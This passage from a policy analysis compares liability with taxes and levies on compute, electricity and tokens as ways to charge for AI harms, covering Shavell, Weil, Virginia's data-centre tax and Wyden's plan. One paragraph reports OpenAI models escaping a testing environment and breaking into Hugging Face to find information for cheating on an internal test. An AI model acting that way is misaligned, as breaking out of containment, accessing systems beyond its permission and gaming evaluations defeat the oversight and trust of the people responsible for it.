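| Ideal | 5 | 6 | 89 | 0 |
| No policy | 0 | 36 | 100 | 2,560.5 |
| Tax of 36 | 0 | 36 | 64 | 1,912.5 |
| Liability, a quarter of harms lead to a claim | 2 | 12 | 95 | 303 |
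| The same liability plus a tax of 9 | 2 | 12 | 86 | 262.5 |

The tax cuts activity by more than a third but leaves each unit as dangerous as before. Liability removes two thirds of the harm per unit, even though three victims in four get nothing. Liability does better than the tax once about 4% of harms lead to a claim. Adding a tax to liability helps much less than it did in the first example, because most of the remaining loss comes from firms that are still too careless, which a tax on activity does not change.

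These results depend on precautions being cheap and effective. If harm per unit were 32 + 4/(1 + e), the best precautions would cut it only from 36 to 34. Liability would then do better than the tax only if more than about 68% of harms led to a claim.

### Where the models can mislead

Shavell conjectures that a tax is probably better for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, because a unit of pollutant does much the same harm whoever releases it and victims can seldom prove the source. He thinks liability is probably better for most other harms. In a longer treatment, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution* (2011), he adds that liability can also be cheaper to run, since courts have work to do only when harm occurs.

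The models give every harm the same chance of leading to a claim. If worse harms are harder to trace, liability loses its main advantage. In the worked example, if half the harms done by the safer firms led to a claim but only a tenth of those done by the dangerous firms, both kinds of firm would expect to pay 5 per unit. Liability would then be a flat charge, set far too low, and the average loss would be 512.5, against 200 for the tax. A company may also be able to lower the chance that its harms lead to a claim. For example, an AI developer that keeps no record of how people use its model makes it harder to prove that the model helped in a crime.

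The models also make the tax look better by assuming that the government knows the average harm. In the example, a tax of 60, twice the right rate, leaves an average loss of 650, the same as having no policy. This matters for AI because nobody has a well-tested estimate of the average harm from an hour of computing.

### Weil's contrast between carbon and AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who used to advocate carbon taxes, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the reasons for taxing carbon are reasons against taxing AI risk. He points out that anybody can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide and look up an estimate of the damage it does, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, he expects that officials can't easily tell how much a developer's actions add to the risk, but that people harmed by an AI system will often be able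 to identify it and the people behind it.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that the victim of a climate disaster would have to sue more or less the whole world. He also says that two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks, depending on how much safety work their developers did, yet a tax on size would charge them equally. He would prefer what he calls a "misalignment tax", a cost that falls on systems whose behaviour departs from what their makers wanted, and he thinks liability comes closest to providing one. He adds that if officials could judge a system's risk accurately when it was released, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

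In Shavell's terms, Weil claims that carbon has a low p and little variation in y, while AI has a fairly high p and a great deal of variation in y. He also claims that AI companies can take precautions that a tax on size would not reward. These are empirical claims, and they can be true of some of AI's external costs and false of others.

AI's resource costs resemble those of carbon emissions, since utilities meter the electricity and each household loses too little to make suing worthwhile. The pollution from a kilowatt-hour varies with the power plants nearby, but a tax office can account for this by region. Weil's argument is about the harm that AI systems do to people, so it is consistent with a tax on data-centre pollution.

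His contrast works best for traceable harms to identifiable victims, such as the attack on the dental practice. A tax on computing would charge the same for that attack as for a harmless request that used as much computing. But p stays at zero unless the practice finds out which model the criminal used. Shavell's first model suggests that liability can still beat a flat tax when only one harm in ten leads to a claim, if a small share of uses does nearly all the damage and the worst harms are as likely as the rest to lead to a claim.

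Weil concedes that he doesn't expect lawsuits over diffuse harms such as political disinformation or election interference. He also describes a case where the chain of causes is too long for liability: one company publishes its model, lagging rivals learn from it and catch up, the leading company rushes to stay ahead, and its rushed product hurts somebody. No court would make the first company pay. Shavell's theory then favours the tax by default, because the chance of being held liable (p) is close to zero. But the tax helps only if the government can estimate the average harm. Nobody knows how much harm an average thousand tokens of text does, and a tax at the wrong rate can be as bad as no tax.

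Neither a simple tax nor simple liability works for catastrophic risk, because nobody can reliably price the risk beforehand or pay for the harm afterwards. Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a system could have caused a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, admits that this fails if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

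That essay also identifies safety research as a precaution that liability rewards too little. A company that discovers how to make models safer saves only on its own damages, even though its rivals can use the discovery too. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies for such research. A tax on computing wouldn't pay for it either, unless the government spent the revenue that way.

The case for liability also weakens if courts apply negligence instead of strict liability, because a company then pays only when the victim can show that it was careless. Weil compares this to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Negligence can therefore encourage companies to take familiar precautions, but it gives them little reason to look for new ones or to do less of a dangerous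 activity, which Shavell's tax would reduce.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

The firms in Shavell's models know how much harm they do. AI developers are much less certain, and they disagree with one another and with governments. Weil himself worries that a company whose leaders don't believe in catastrophic risk will ignore the threat of paying for it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses how such disagreement affects both kinds of charge.

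Their model has one developer, N households and two periods. The developer can release an algorithm to everybody at once or beta test it on a limited group first. Each added user does some harm to every household, and the developer bears at most a tiny share of it. The developer expects no more harm than the regulator expects, and the regulator can't find out how much the developer expects.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat liability as a tax on the harm that actually happens. Liability works perfectly if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will owe, and it releases too much. Suppose an algorithm would bring benefits worth $100 million, and the regulator expects harm of $150 million while the developer expects $40 million. Even a developer who is certain to pay for all the harm would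 release it, expecting to gain $60 million, although the regulator expects society to lose $50 million.

A tax on expected harm handles this case better, because the developer pays the regulator's estimate of the harm regardless of its own beliefs. Once the test results are in, the regulator can charge nothing for an algorithm that does more good than harm and take the whole sale price of one that doesn't, so optimistic and pessimistic developers both make the right choice. The tax works less well earlier, when the developer decides how many people to test on. Optimists expect good test results and choose larger groups than pessimists do, so no single rate suits them all. In theory the regulator could adjust the rate to each developer's beliefs, but pessimists would pay less, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

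Guerreiro and colleagues propose a limit on numbers instead. If the regulator thinks the risk is low, it allows full release. Otherwise it requires a test on a capped number of people, and uses the results to approve the algorithm or withdraw it. The best cap is

μ₁ = κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number of testers that is sure to produce an informative result. The figure α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning something grows with the number of testers, and Λ is the later value of that information divided by the net harm each extra tester does now. Any developer left alone would choose a bigger test than this, so all of them fill the cap, and the regulator doesn't have to ask what they believe. Financial regulators in many countries already run limited trials of this kind.

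The proposal looks better than taxes partly because Guerreiro and colleagues compare it with taxes at a constant rate per user. They show that a tax can do equally well if it takes all the developer's revenue whenever the number of users is not the right one, though such a tax is in effect a cap. They also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer in the example above was right about the $40 million, the regulator cost society $60 million by stopping the release. Weil doubts that Congress would know better than the companies.

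A test also has to reveal the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow that κ could equal the whole population, so that only full release is sure to be informative. This may well be true of misinformation, since its effects depend on how many people see it. The second stage is also useful only if the developer can still withdraw the algorithm. If it can't, the regulator in their model can only allow or forbid release. A company that publishes its AI model's trained parameters for anyone to copy can't withdraw those copies.

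In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that mandatory testing combined with liability achieved the ideal outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers could pay only part of the damage. In the 2026 version, testing followed by approval is enough, and the recommended policy no longer includes liability. They still think liability works well where developers know much more than regulators but mostly agree with them about the risk, and where courts can make developers pay.

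So the result weakens liability more than it weakens the tax. In the worked example, a firm that expects to do only half the harm it really does responds to liability as if half its victims had decided not to sue. If p is already one half, the firm expects to pay for a quarter of its true harm, the average loss rises to about 366, and the tax of 30 is clearly better. With that p, liability stays ahead only if firms underestimate their harm by less than about 11%. But where one firm in ten does nearly all the damage, liability would still beat the tax even if firms underestimated their harm by 80%.

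The comparison also depends on what the regulator knows. Guerreiro and colleagues assume the regulator has an estimate of the harm from the particular algorithm, while Shavell assumes the tax office knows only the average harm for all firms. A regulator with a good estimate for each model needs liability much less. A regulator that can only count computing hours has the same problem as Shavell's tax office, and must also deal with developers' optimism.

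To correct for developers' optimism, Weil would make AI companies buy liability insurance before they release a dangerous system. An insurer that expects large claims will charge a high premium, whatever the developer believes. Weil's plan still includes insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice for a talk Weil gave in February. But major insurers have recently moved to exclude AI from their corporate policies, as Guerreiro and colleagues note, so some developers might find no cover at any price. Because insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, compulsory insurance can correct a developer's optimism but adds nothing for harms that never lead to a claim.

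## How well do compute and energy track AI's harms?

Shavell's models show that a flat tax does worse as harm varies more between the firms that pay it. A levy on electricity or computing rises in proportion to use, so it captures some of that variation if heavier users also do more harm. A carbon tax captures nearly all of it, because a fuel's carbon content almost completely determines its emissions. Electricity and computing track harm less closely, and economists have a way to measure the relationship.

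### Scoring a tax on the wrong thing

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, asked how much a government loses when it can't tax harm and taxes something related to it instead. They list products with the harm that one unit of each does, then draw the straight line that best predicts harm from the thing taxed. This is a regression, and R² measures its fit from 0 (the line predicts nothing) to 1 (every product sits exactly on the line). Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the possible gain that the tax captures.

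The reason lies in what a wrong tax rate costs. If the tax on product j differs from its harm by e_j, buyers choose the wrong quantity, and the loss grows with the square of e_j. Adding up over all the products gives

Loss = ½ × s × Σ e_j²

where s is the number of units that buyers give up when the tax rises by a dollar. A regression line is the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. So the best tax that a government can build on, say, a car's fuel rating is the regression line itself.

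The "possible gain" is the improvement over a flat tax, which is the same for every product and right on average. An R² of 0 therefore means that the tax does no better than a flat one, which may still be much better than no tax.

The result depends on three conditions. The harm from one unit of each product must stay the same regardless of the tax. Purchases must change linearly with price over the range of taxes in question. And the errors in the tax must be unrelated to how sharply buyers cut back on a product and how readily they swap one product for another. If products that the tax gets wrong in the same way are close substitutes, R² understates how well the tax performs, because even a perfect tax would give buyers little reason to switch between them. If products with similar ratings are close substitutes, R² overstates how well it performs.

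A tax that looks sensible can track harm poorly, as American fuel-economy rules show. The rules work like a tax that rises with the fuel a car burns per mile, but a car's effect on the climate depends on the carbon dioxide it emits over its whole life, and some models last for many more miles than others. Across car models, Jacobsen and colleagues found an R² of 0.29 between fuel use per mile and lifetime emissions. The rules therefore capture less than a third of the benefit a policy that also counted longevity would add to a flat tax.

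Random error mattered far less. When American regulators changed their laboratory test for fuel economy, the researchers could compare the old, noisier ratings with the new ones. A policy that used the old ratings still captured more than 95% of the gain. So a tax base can work well even if it is slightly inaccurate for every product, but it works badly if it leaves out something important, such as how far people drive the car.

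### Four AI services

Suppose four AI services use 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of compute per query. The table gives two made-up sets of harms and, for each set, the best tax that combines a fixed charge per query with a rate per unit of compute. Harms and taxes are in cents per query.

| Compute per query | Harm, case A | Best compute tax, case A | Harm, case B | Best compute tax, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
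| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 | 3.94 |

R² is 0.36 in case A and above 0.99 in case B. Suppose each service loses 1,000 queries for every cent of tax. In case A, society loses $150 with no tax, $25 with a flat tax of 2.5 cents a query, and $16 with the compute tax. The compute tax removes $9 of the $25 loss that remains under the flat tax, or 36%, which matches the R². Compared with no tax, it removes $134 of the $150 loss, but the flat tax removes $125 without anyone measuring compute. In case B, the compute tax leaves a loss of only 6 cents.

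A plain levy on compute would do worse, because it has no fixed charge per query. In case A, the best such levy is about 0.93 cents per unit of compute, and it captures 23% of the gain instead of 36%.

R² also leaves out the benefit of precautions, because the method holds the harm from each query constant. It counts only the gain from people using harmful services less.

### Damage per kilowatt-hour

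Among the input levies, one on electricity should track pollution best, because power plants burn fuel to generate electricity. A levy on computing tracks it less closely, because two chips can use very different amounts of power to do the same number of operations, and the levy gives a data centre's operator no reason to buy the more efficient one.

But the damage from a kilowatt-hour depends on which power plant produces more when a data centre draws more. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and a coal plant about 1. At the $190 a ton that Muller uses, the gas plant does 7.6 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour and the coal plant 19 cents. If the extra power comes from wind that would otherwise go to waste, the damage is close to zero.

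If each of these three sources supplies a grid's extra power a third of the time, the best flat levy is the average damage, about 8.9 cents. Under the method's conditions, it achieves about 56% of the improvement over no levy that a levy matched to each hour's damage would achieve. On a grid where gas plants nearly always supply the extra power, a flat levy would do almost as well as an hourly one.

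The closest evidence on hours concerns the price of electricity, not its pollution. Generating electricity costs much more in some hours than in others, but most customers pay a rate that ignores this. Jacobsen and colleagues found that realistic rates that vary by time or date captured only a modest share of the gain from prices that follow the true cost hour by hour. A fixed timetable may be just as poor at capturing changes in pollution, though they did not test that.

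Their result on location was more encouraging. They studied the carbon dioxide from running refrigerators in different parts of the United States and concluded that ignoring location costs society little. That finding probably doesn't carry over to data centres. A household chooses which refrigerator to buy but has to run it at home, while a data-centre company also chooses the region. Suppose power is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper where coal plants supply the extra demand than where gas plants do. Under a uniform levy, the company builds in the coal region, saving 5 cents on each kilowatt-hour and doing 11.4 cents more damage. The tax office can prevent this by setting a different rate for each region.

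Soot and sulphur make location matter more, since their damage depends on who lives downwind, but greenhouse gases make up most of Muller's total. The dispute over whether a ton of carbon dioxide does $190 or $50 of damage affects the right rate for the levy but not the R² for carbon damage, because a different figure scales the carbon damage of every kilowatt-hour by the same factor.

### Training compute as a sign of capability

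For misuse and accidents, the argument for charging on compute is that more computing makes a model more capable, or able to do more and harder tasks, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Most of the research on the first claim comes from a debate about legal thresholds, which put a model under extra rules once its training passes a certain number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so reaching the American threshold in a week would take about half a million of them.

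In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for these thresholds. Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Compute is also easy to count, a company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the company's secrets. There is no standard method of counting, but they didn't think this mattered much when the largest training runs were growing about fourfold each year. The fuel-economy result supports them on this point, since noise in a rating does little harm.

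The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted, calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that her paper misjudged what thresholds are for. They wanted to use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and called it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. A levy on compute would rely on the proxy more heavily than they did, since it would determine how much each company pays.

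The main trouble is that developers keep finding ways to train the same quality of model with less computing. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, showed that the computing needed to match a landmark image-recognition system of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then fitted

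C = k × log F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of training operations and b stands for the quality of the training methods. Within a family of models that share the same methods, capability rises by a fixed step each time training compute multiplies by a fixed amount. With their average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Meanwhile b rose by about 0.3 a year among leading models, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

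A levy at a fixed rate per operation would shrink just as fast. If a model owed $6 million this year, an equally capable model would owe $1 million next year. The tax office could raise the rate to compensate, but it wouldn't know by how much. Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly fall at anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, because the three model families they used gave very different values of k. Heim and Koessler thought "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods, was a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Companies also keep their methods secret.

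If every developer improved at the same speed, a correctly set levy would still charge the right companies in the right proportions. R² falls when developers differ from one another at a given time.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

There is now some evidence that training compute and capability do diverge. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10²⁶-operation model but that the company's future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 still used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic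 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that compute tracks progress at the frontier less accurately than people expect. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. If that's right, a compute levy would charge Anthropic less than a rival for an equally capable model, regardless of the harm each model caused.

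backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the word "most" allows for the company's largest models to have used more. The largest models may therefore still be the most capable, in which case compute would keep some value as a signal.

Kaplan's data also show how much the later stages of training matter. Developers first train a model to predict text, measuring its errors as "pretraining loss", and then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different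 data, so comparisons between them are rough.

This weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pretraining compute, which was that later stages then usually used about 1% of the total. A levy that followed their advice today would ignore the training stage that made o3 stronger than GPT-4.5. A levy on all compute would at least count that stage.

Compute still matters, and McCandlish himself calls it an important foundation of AI research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improved methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A company with little compute can't get the full benefit of a method that helps only at scale, so capability tracks compute more closely than the sixfold yearly fall might suggest.

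### Capability that comes without the training bill

A developer can also get a capable model through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and ends up nearly as good for much less computing. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so their sixfold figure doesn't count this saving. Fine-tuning, or giving a finished model a little more training for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Someone who fine-tunes a published model to answer the dangerous requests it used to refuse would owe almost nothing under a compute levy. The original developer would have paid nearly all of the levy, whether or not anybody misused the model.

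Companies can also use more compute while a model runs, letting it work through a problem at length or try many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below a training threshold match models above it. A model of GPT-4's standard could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal running compute. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which use extra compute in this way.

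A levy on all computing has an advantage over a threshold on training compute, which misses everything that happens after training. Extending the threshold to include the compute used to run a model would make the model's legal status depend on how each customer used it, whereas a levy would charge for the extra hours of computing.

However, a levy on all computing falls on much besides advanced AI models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI computing. Google and Meta together own about a third of the total, much of which runs Google's cloud business and the systems that recommend videos and posts. If a levy is meant to charge for the danger of a model that can write attack code, companies that have built no such model would pay a large part of it.

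### From capability to harm

The second step of the argument is weaker than the first. Skill at finding holes in software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to increase the potential for harm, partly because more people will rely on them, so failures will do more damage. They also point out that harm depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can cope with an attack.

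Suppose training compute explained 80% of the differences in capability between models, and capability explained 30% of the differences in harm per query. If compute affected harm only through capability, it would explain 80% of 30%, or 24%, of the differences in harm per query. Nobody has measured either percentage for real AI services, and 30% may be too high. Like a car's fuel rating, a model's training compute is the same for every user and doesn't show how much or how dangerously each one will use it.

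Misuse is also rare, and a flat tax barely helps when a few users do nearly all the harm, as with the one dangerous firm in ten in Shavell's first model. Suppose one query in a hundred does a dollar of harm and the rest do none. The best flat charge is then one cent a query. Under the same conditions as before, it achieves only 1% of the improvement over no charge that a charge on the harm itself would. A compute levy does no better if the harmful queries use no more compute than the rest. Real harmful queries are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, though some do far more than a dollar of harm.

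Some harm happens before a company sells any queries. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A token tax on sales would have raised nothing from this episode, and a compute levy would have charged the same for it as for an uneventful test that used the same amount of compute.

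California's AI safety law didn't cover the break-in either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez says the duty to report generally applies when an incident leads to injury or damage, so the compute threshold may not be the whole explanation.

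Diffuse harms also vary in how well they can be tracked. When the harm comes from the volume of generated material, as when an editor has to read hundreds of generated submissions, a count of tokens might track it tolerably well. Compute would track it less well, because generating a minute of harmless video takes far more computing than generating a page of convincing lies.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a related problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, firms in many sectors decide when to adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might be misused, and society learns about the danger only over time. Firms adopt it inefficiently because they don't bear all of the damage. Uniform regulation across sectors helps but generally doesn't achieve the best outcome.

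A levy on computing is regulation of this kind, since it adds the same amount to the cost of an hour on a chip in a hospital, a bank and a video-game studio. It can't slow adoption in the riskier sectors without also slowing it in the safer ones. Jacobsen and colleagues would describe the sector as a missing variable, like a car's lifetime mileage. A government could set a different rate for each sector, as it could set a different electricity levy for each region. But a company renting chips may not tell the cloud provider what it uses them for, whereas a data centre can't hide which grid it is on.

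### Catastrophic risk

The case for using compute as a proxy for harm is strongest for catastrophic risk, because perhaps only the most capable models could escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. But this supports using compute as a filter more than as the basis for a levy. A filter only has to separate models that might be dangerous from those that almost certainly aren't. Experts can then test the flagged models, so a false alarm leads to just one round of testing. A levy has to charge each model the right amount, with no later stage at which anyone corrects mistakes.

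Compute thresholds also need constant adjustment. In April 2025 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would have passed 10²⁶, which could overwhelm the officials who have to check them. Anthropic's disclosure points to the opposite danger, that strong models stay below the threshold. Since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler foresaw reasons to adjust in both directions, lowering a threshold as training methods improve and raising it if the models above it prove harmless.

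Jacobsen and colleagues' method can't score how well a levy tracks catastrophic harm. It requires a figure for the harm each product does, and nobody has one for catastrophes. It also assumes that total harm equals harm per unit times the number of units. But a model that answers a billion ordinary questions may be no more likely to cause a disaster than one that answers a thousand questions from a dangerous user.

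## Which levies on compute, energy and tokens exist or are proposed?

On 1 July 2026 Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, began taxing the electricity they use. Faivre and Cen describe this as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data-centre power. Most other levies on AI's inputs are still proposals, and few are based on an estimate of harm. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel of the Tax Policy Center complain that people are debating which tax to use before settling what it is for.

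### Virginia's electricity tax

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), part of the state budget, charges data centre operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use until the end of June 2028. If several companies share a building, whoever pays the utility bill owes the tax. The tax also covers power that a data centre generates itself, so an operator can't avoid it by installing gas turbines. Buildings that mainly provide internet access or other communications services are exempt.

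An operator can pay less by using less electricity, for example with more efficient chips or cooling, but not by using cleaner electricity. Haner points out in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that the rate is the same for both sources. In the terms of Mansur's carbon model, the tax rewards cutting output but not switching fuel. An earlier, narrower plan in the state Senate would have put a tiered fee on data centres' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

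The budget text contains no estimate of the harm a kilowatt-hour does. The rate looks more like it was set to meet a revenue target. The state expects the tax to raise $600 million in the first year, and the budget caps the amount that can go to general spending at $600 million a year. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising $600 million requires taxing about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Muller estimates pollution damage at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly nine times the tax, and the lower figure of 4 cents is nearly four times the tax.

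The $600 million limit also weakens the tax as data centres grow. The state will refund anything above it to the operators, in proportion to what each one paid. If all data centres together use Q kilowatt-hours and one operator uses q, then once the limit applies that operator ends up paying

$600 million × q / Q

leaving aside the cost of running the scheme. At 80 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average charge would drop to 0.75 cents. An operator with a quarter of the total would pay only about 0.56 cents for one more kilowatt-hour, because part of the extra tax comes back to it as a refund. The total charge would stop growing while the pollution went on growing.

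Virginia officials expected the state's new tax on data center power consumption to raise about $100 million in July and August, but they collected about $26 million (Scott, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, 2026). Receipts rose to $66.5 million in October, bringing the total for the first four months of the fiscal year to $91.4 million (Schmidt, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*, 2026). To reach $600 million by the end of June, the state needs to collect about $64 million a month over the remaining eight months. October's receipts were slightly above that, though they may include late payments for earlier months.

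Yancey (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, that revenue from taxing data centres' electricity is helping to hold down insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians. That could give the state a reason to want more data centres, which is awkward for anyone who wants the tax to reduce harm.

### Paying for reserved power

Ohio has a charge that fits its harm more closely, though it is a utility tariff, not a tax. Before a large data centre opens, the utility builds lines and substations to supply the power the company has requested. If the company uses less than that, the equipment still has to be paid for, and regulators may let the utility recover the cost from other customers. AEP Ohio, which serves a cluster of data centres, told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

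Faivre and Cen explain that Ohio's regulators now make large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. For example, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 must pay for at least 85. Other customers might then have to cover the cost of at most 15 megawatts, instead of the 60 they might have to cover if the company paid only for what it used.

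Here the harm comes from the input itself, because reserving the power causes the cost, whatever the company later computes and however clean the electricity is. A tax on kilowatt-hours would miss that cost, since the company would owe nothing for the 60 megawatts it left unused. Under the tariff, a company can lower its bill by asking only for the power it needs, which is what other customers would want it to do. But grid equipment usually lasts for decades, so a company that leaves after 12 years may leave part of the cost unpaid.

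Virginia is doing something similar alongside its tax. From January 2027, large users there must pay for at least 85% of the local and long-distance grid capacity they contract for, and 60% of the generating capacity, according to the American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. The lower figure for generation makes sense because it is easier to sell a power plant's output to someone else than to find another use for a line to one building. In August 2026 state regulators also ordered the utility Dominion Energy to change how it spreads its transmission costs, which should shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs from the public to data centres (Aton, *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, 2026).

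Of the charges described here, those set by regulated utilities come closest to a rate based on harm, because they start from the cost of the utility's equipment. They cover grid costs but not pollution.

### Levies on computing and chips

Faivre and Cen compare three charges for the strain data centres put on power and water supplies. The first is an excise (a tax on a specific item) on electricity and water, the second is a tax on buying data-centre computing, and the third is a tax on tokens. The table also covers chips, and separates the responses a government would want from those it wouldn't.

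| Charge | Ways to pay less that reduce harm | Ways to pay less that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity excise | More efficient chips, cooling and models | Computing somewhere without the tax |
| Water excise | Using recycled water instead of drinking water | Cooling with air, which usually takes more electricity |
| Tax on bought computing | Smaller training runs, better training methods | Building one's own data centre |
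| Chip tax | Buying fewer chips | Keeping old chips that use more power |
| Token tax | Shorter answers, fewer queries | Running a published model on one's own machines |

A tax on bought computing covers both training and everyday use. It could be a percentage of the price or a fixed sum per hour. A percentage automatically accounts for an hour on a new chip being worth more than one on an old chip. But it fails when a company computes in its own data centre, because no sale takes place. Faivre and Cen would extend the tax to internal use, and then only an hourly charge works. A uniform hourly charge would favour the newest chips, which do more in an hour.

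Faivre and Cen also warn against taxing every kind of training. Companies that build products on someone else's model usually train it further for their own purpose, and a tax might lead them to use it unmodified. Developers also teach models to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, so the tax would make that precaution more expensive.

Chip taxes would fall on importers, exporters or data-centre operators. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment, a tariff on AI chips and an export fee among the options. The owner pays once, however much it uses the chip. For example, a 10% levy on a $30,000 chip that lasts four years would come to about 14 cents per hour of use if the chip runs 60% of the time, and less than 10 cents if it runs 90% of the time. A chip tax therefore charges least per hour to the companies that use their chips most, and those chips also use the most electricity.

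Faivre and Cen don't propose a rate for any of these and note that the damage is hard to estimate. They suggest another basis, the cost of supervising the industry. American tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their own regulator. The sums needed for AI are small compared with the taxes under discussion. Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. Virginia's electricity tax raised more than six times that in October alone.

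### Senator Wyden's excise plan

In August 2026 Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a federal tax on data centres. Under the committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), operators would pay a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts, with no deduction for costs. Small local operators and companies' own small IT departments would be exempt. All but the largest companies would also get relief for equipment installed before 2024, so a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would owe 20% less.

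The staff describe a minimum tax base for the largest companies, so that a company computing in its own data centre would owe tax even if it had no receipts. The government would add up the data centre's costs, including wages, electricity and part of the cost of its buildings and machines, then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The company would pay tax on that total or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. If the costs came to $800 million a year and the margin was 10%, a 3% tax on the minimum would be $26.4 million, even if the operator sold no computing. The staff suggest the minimum might cover, for example, operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and data centres that mostly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

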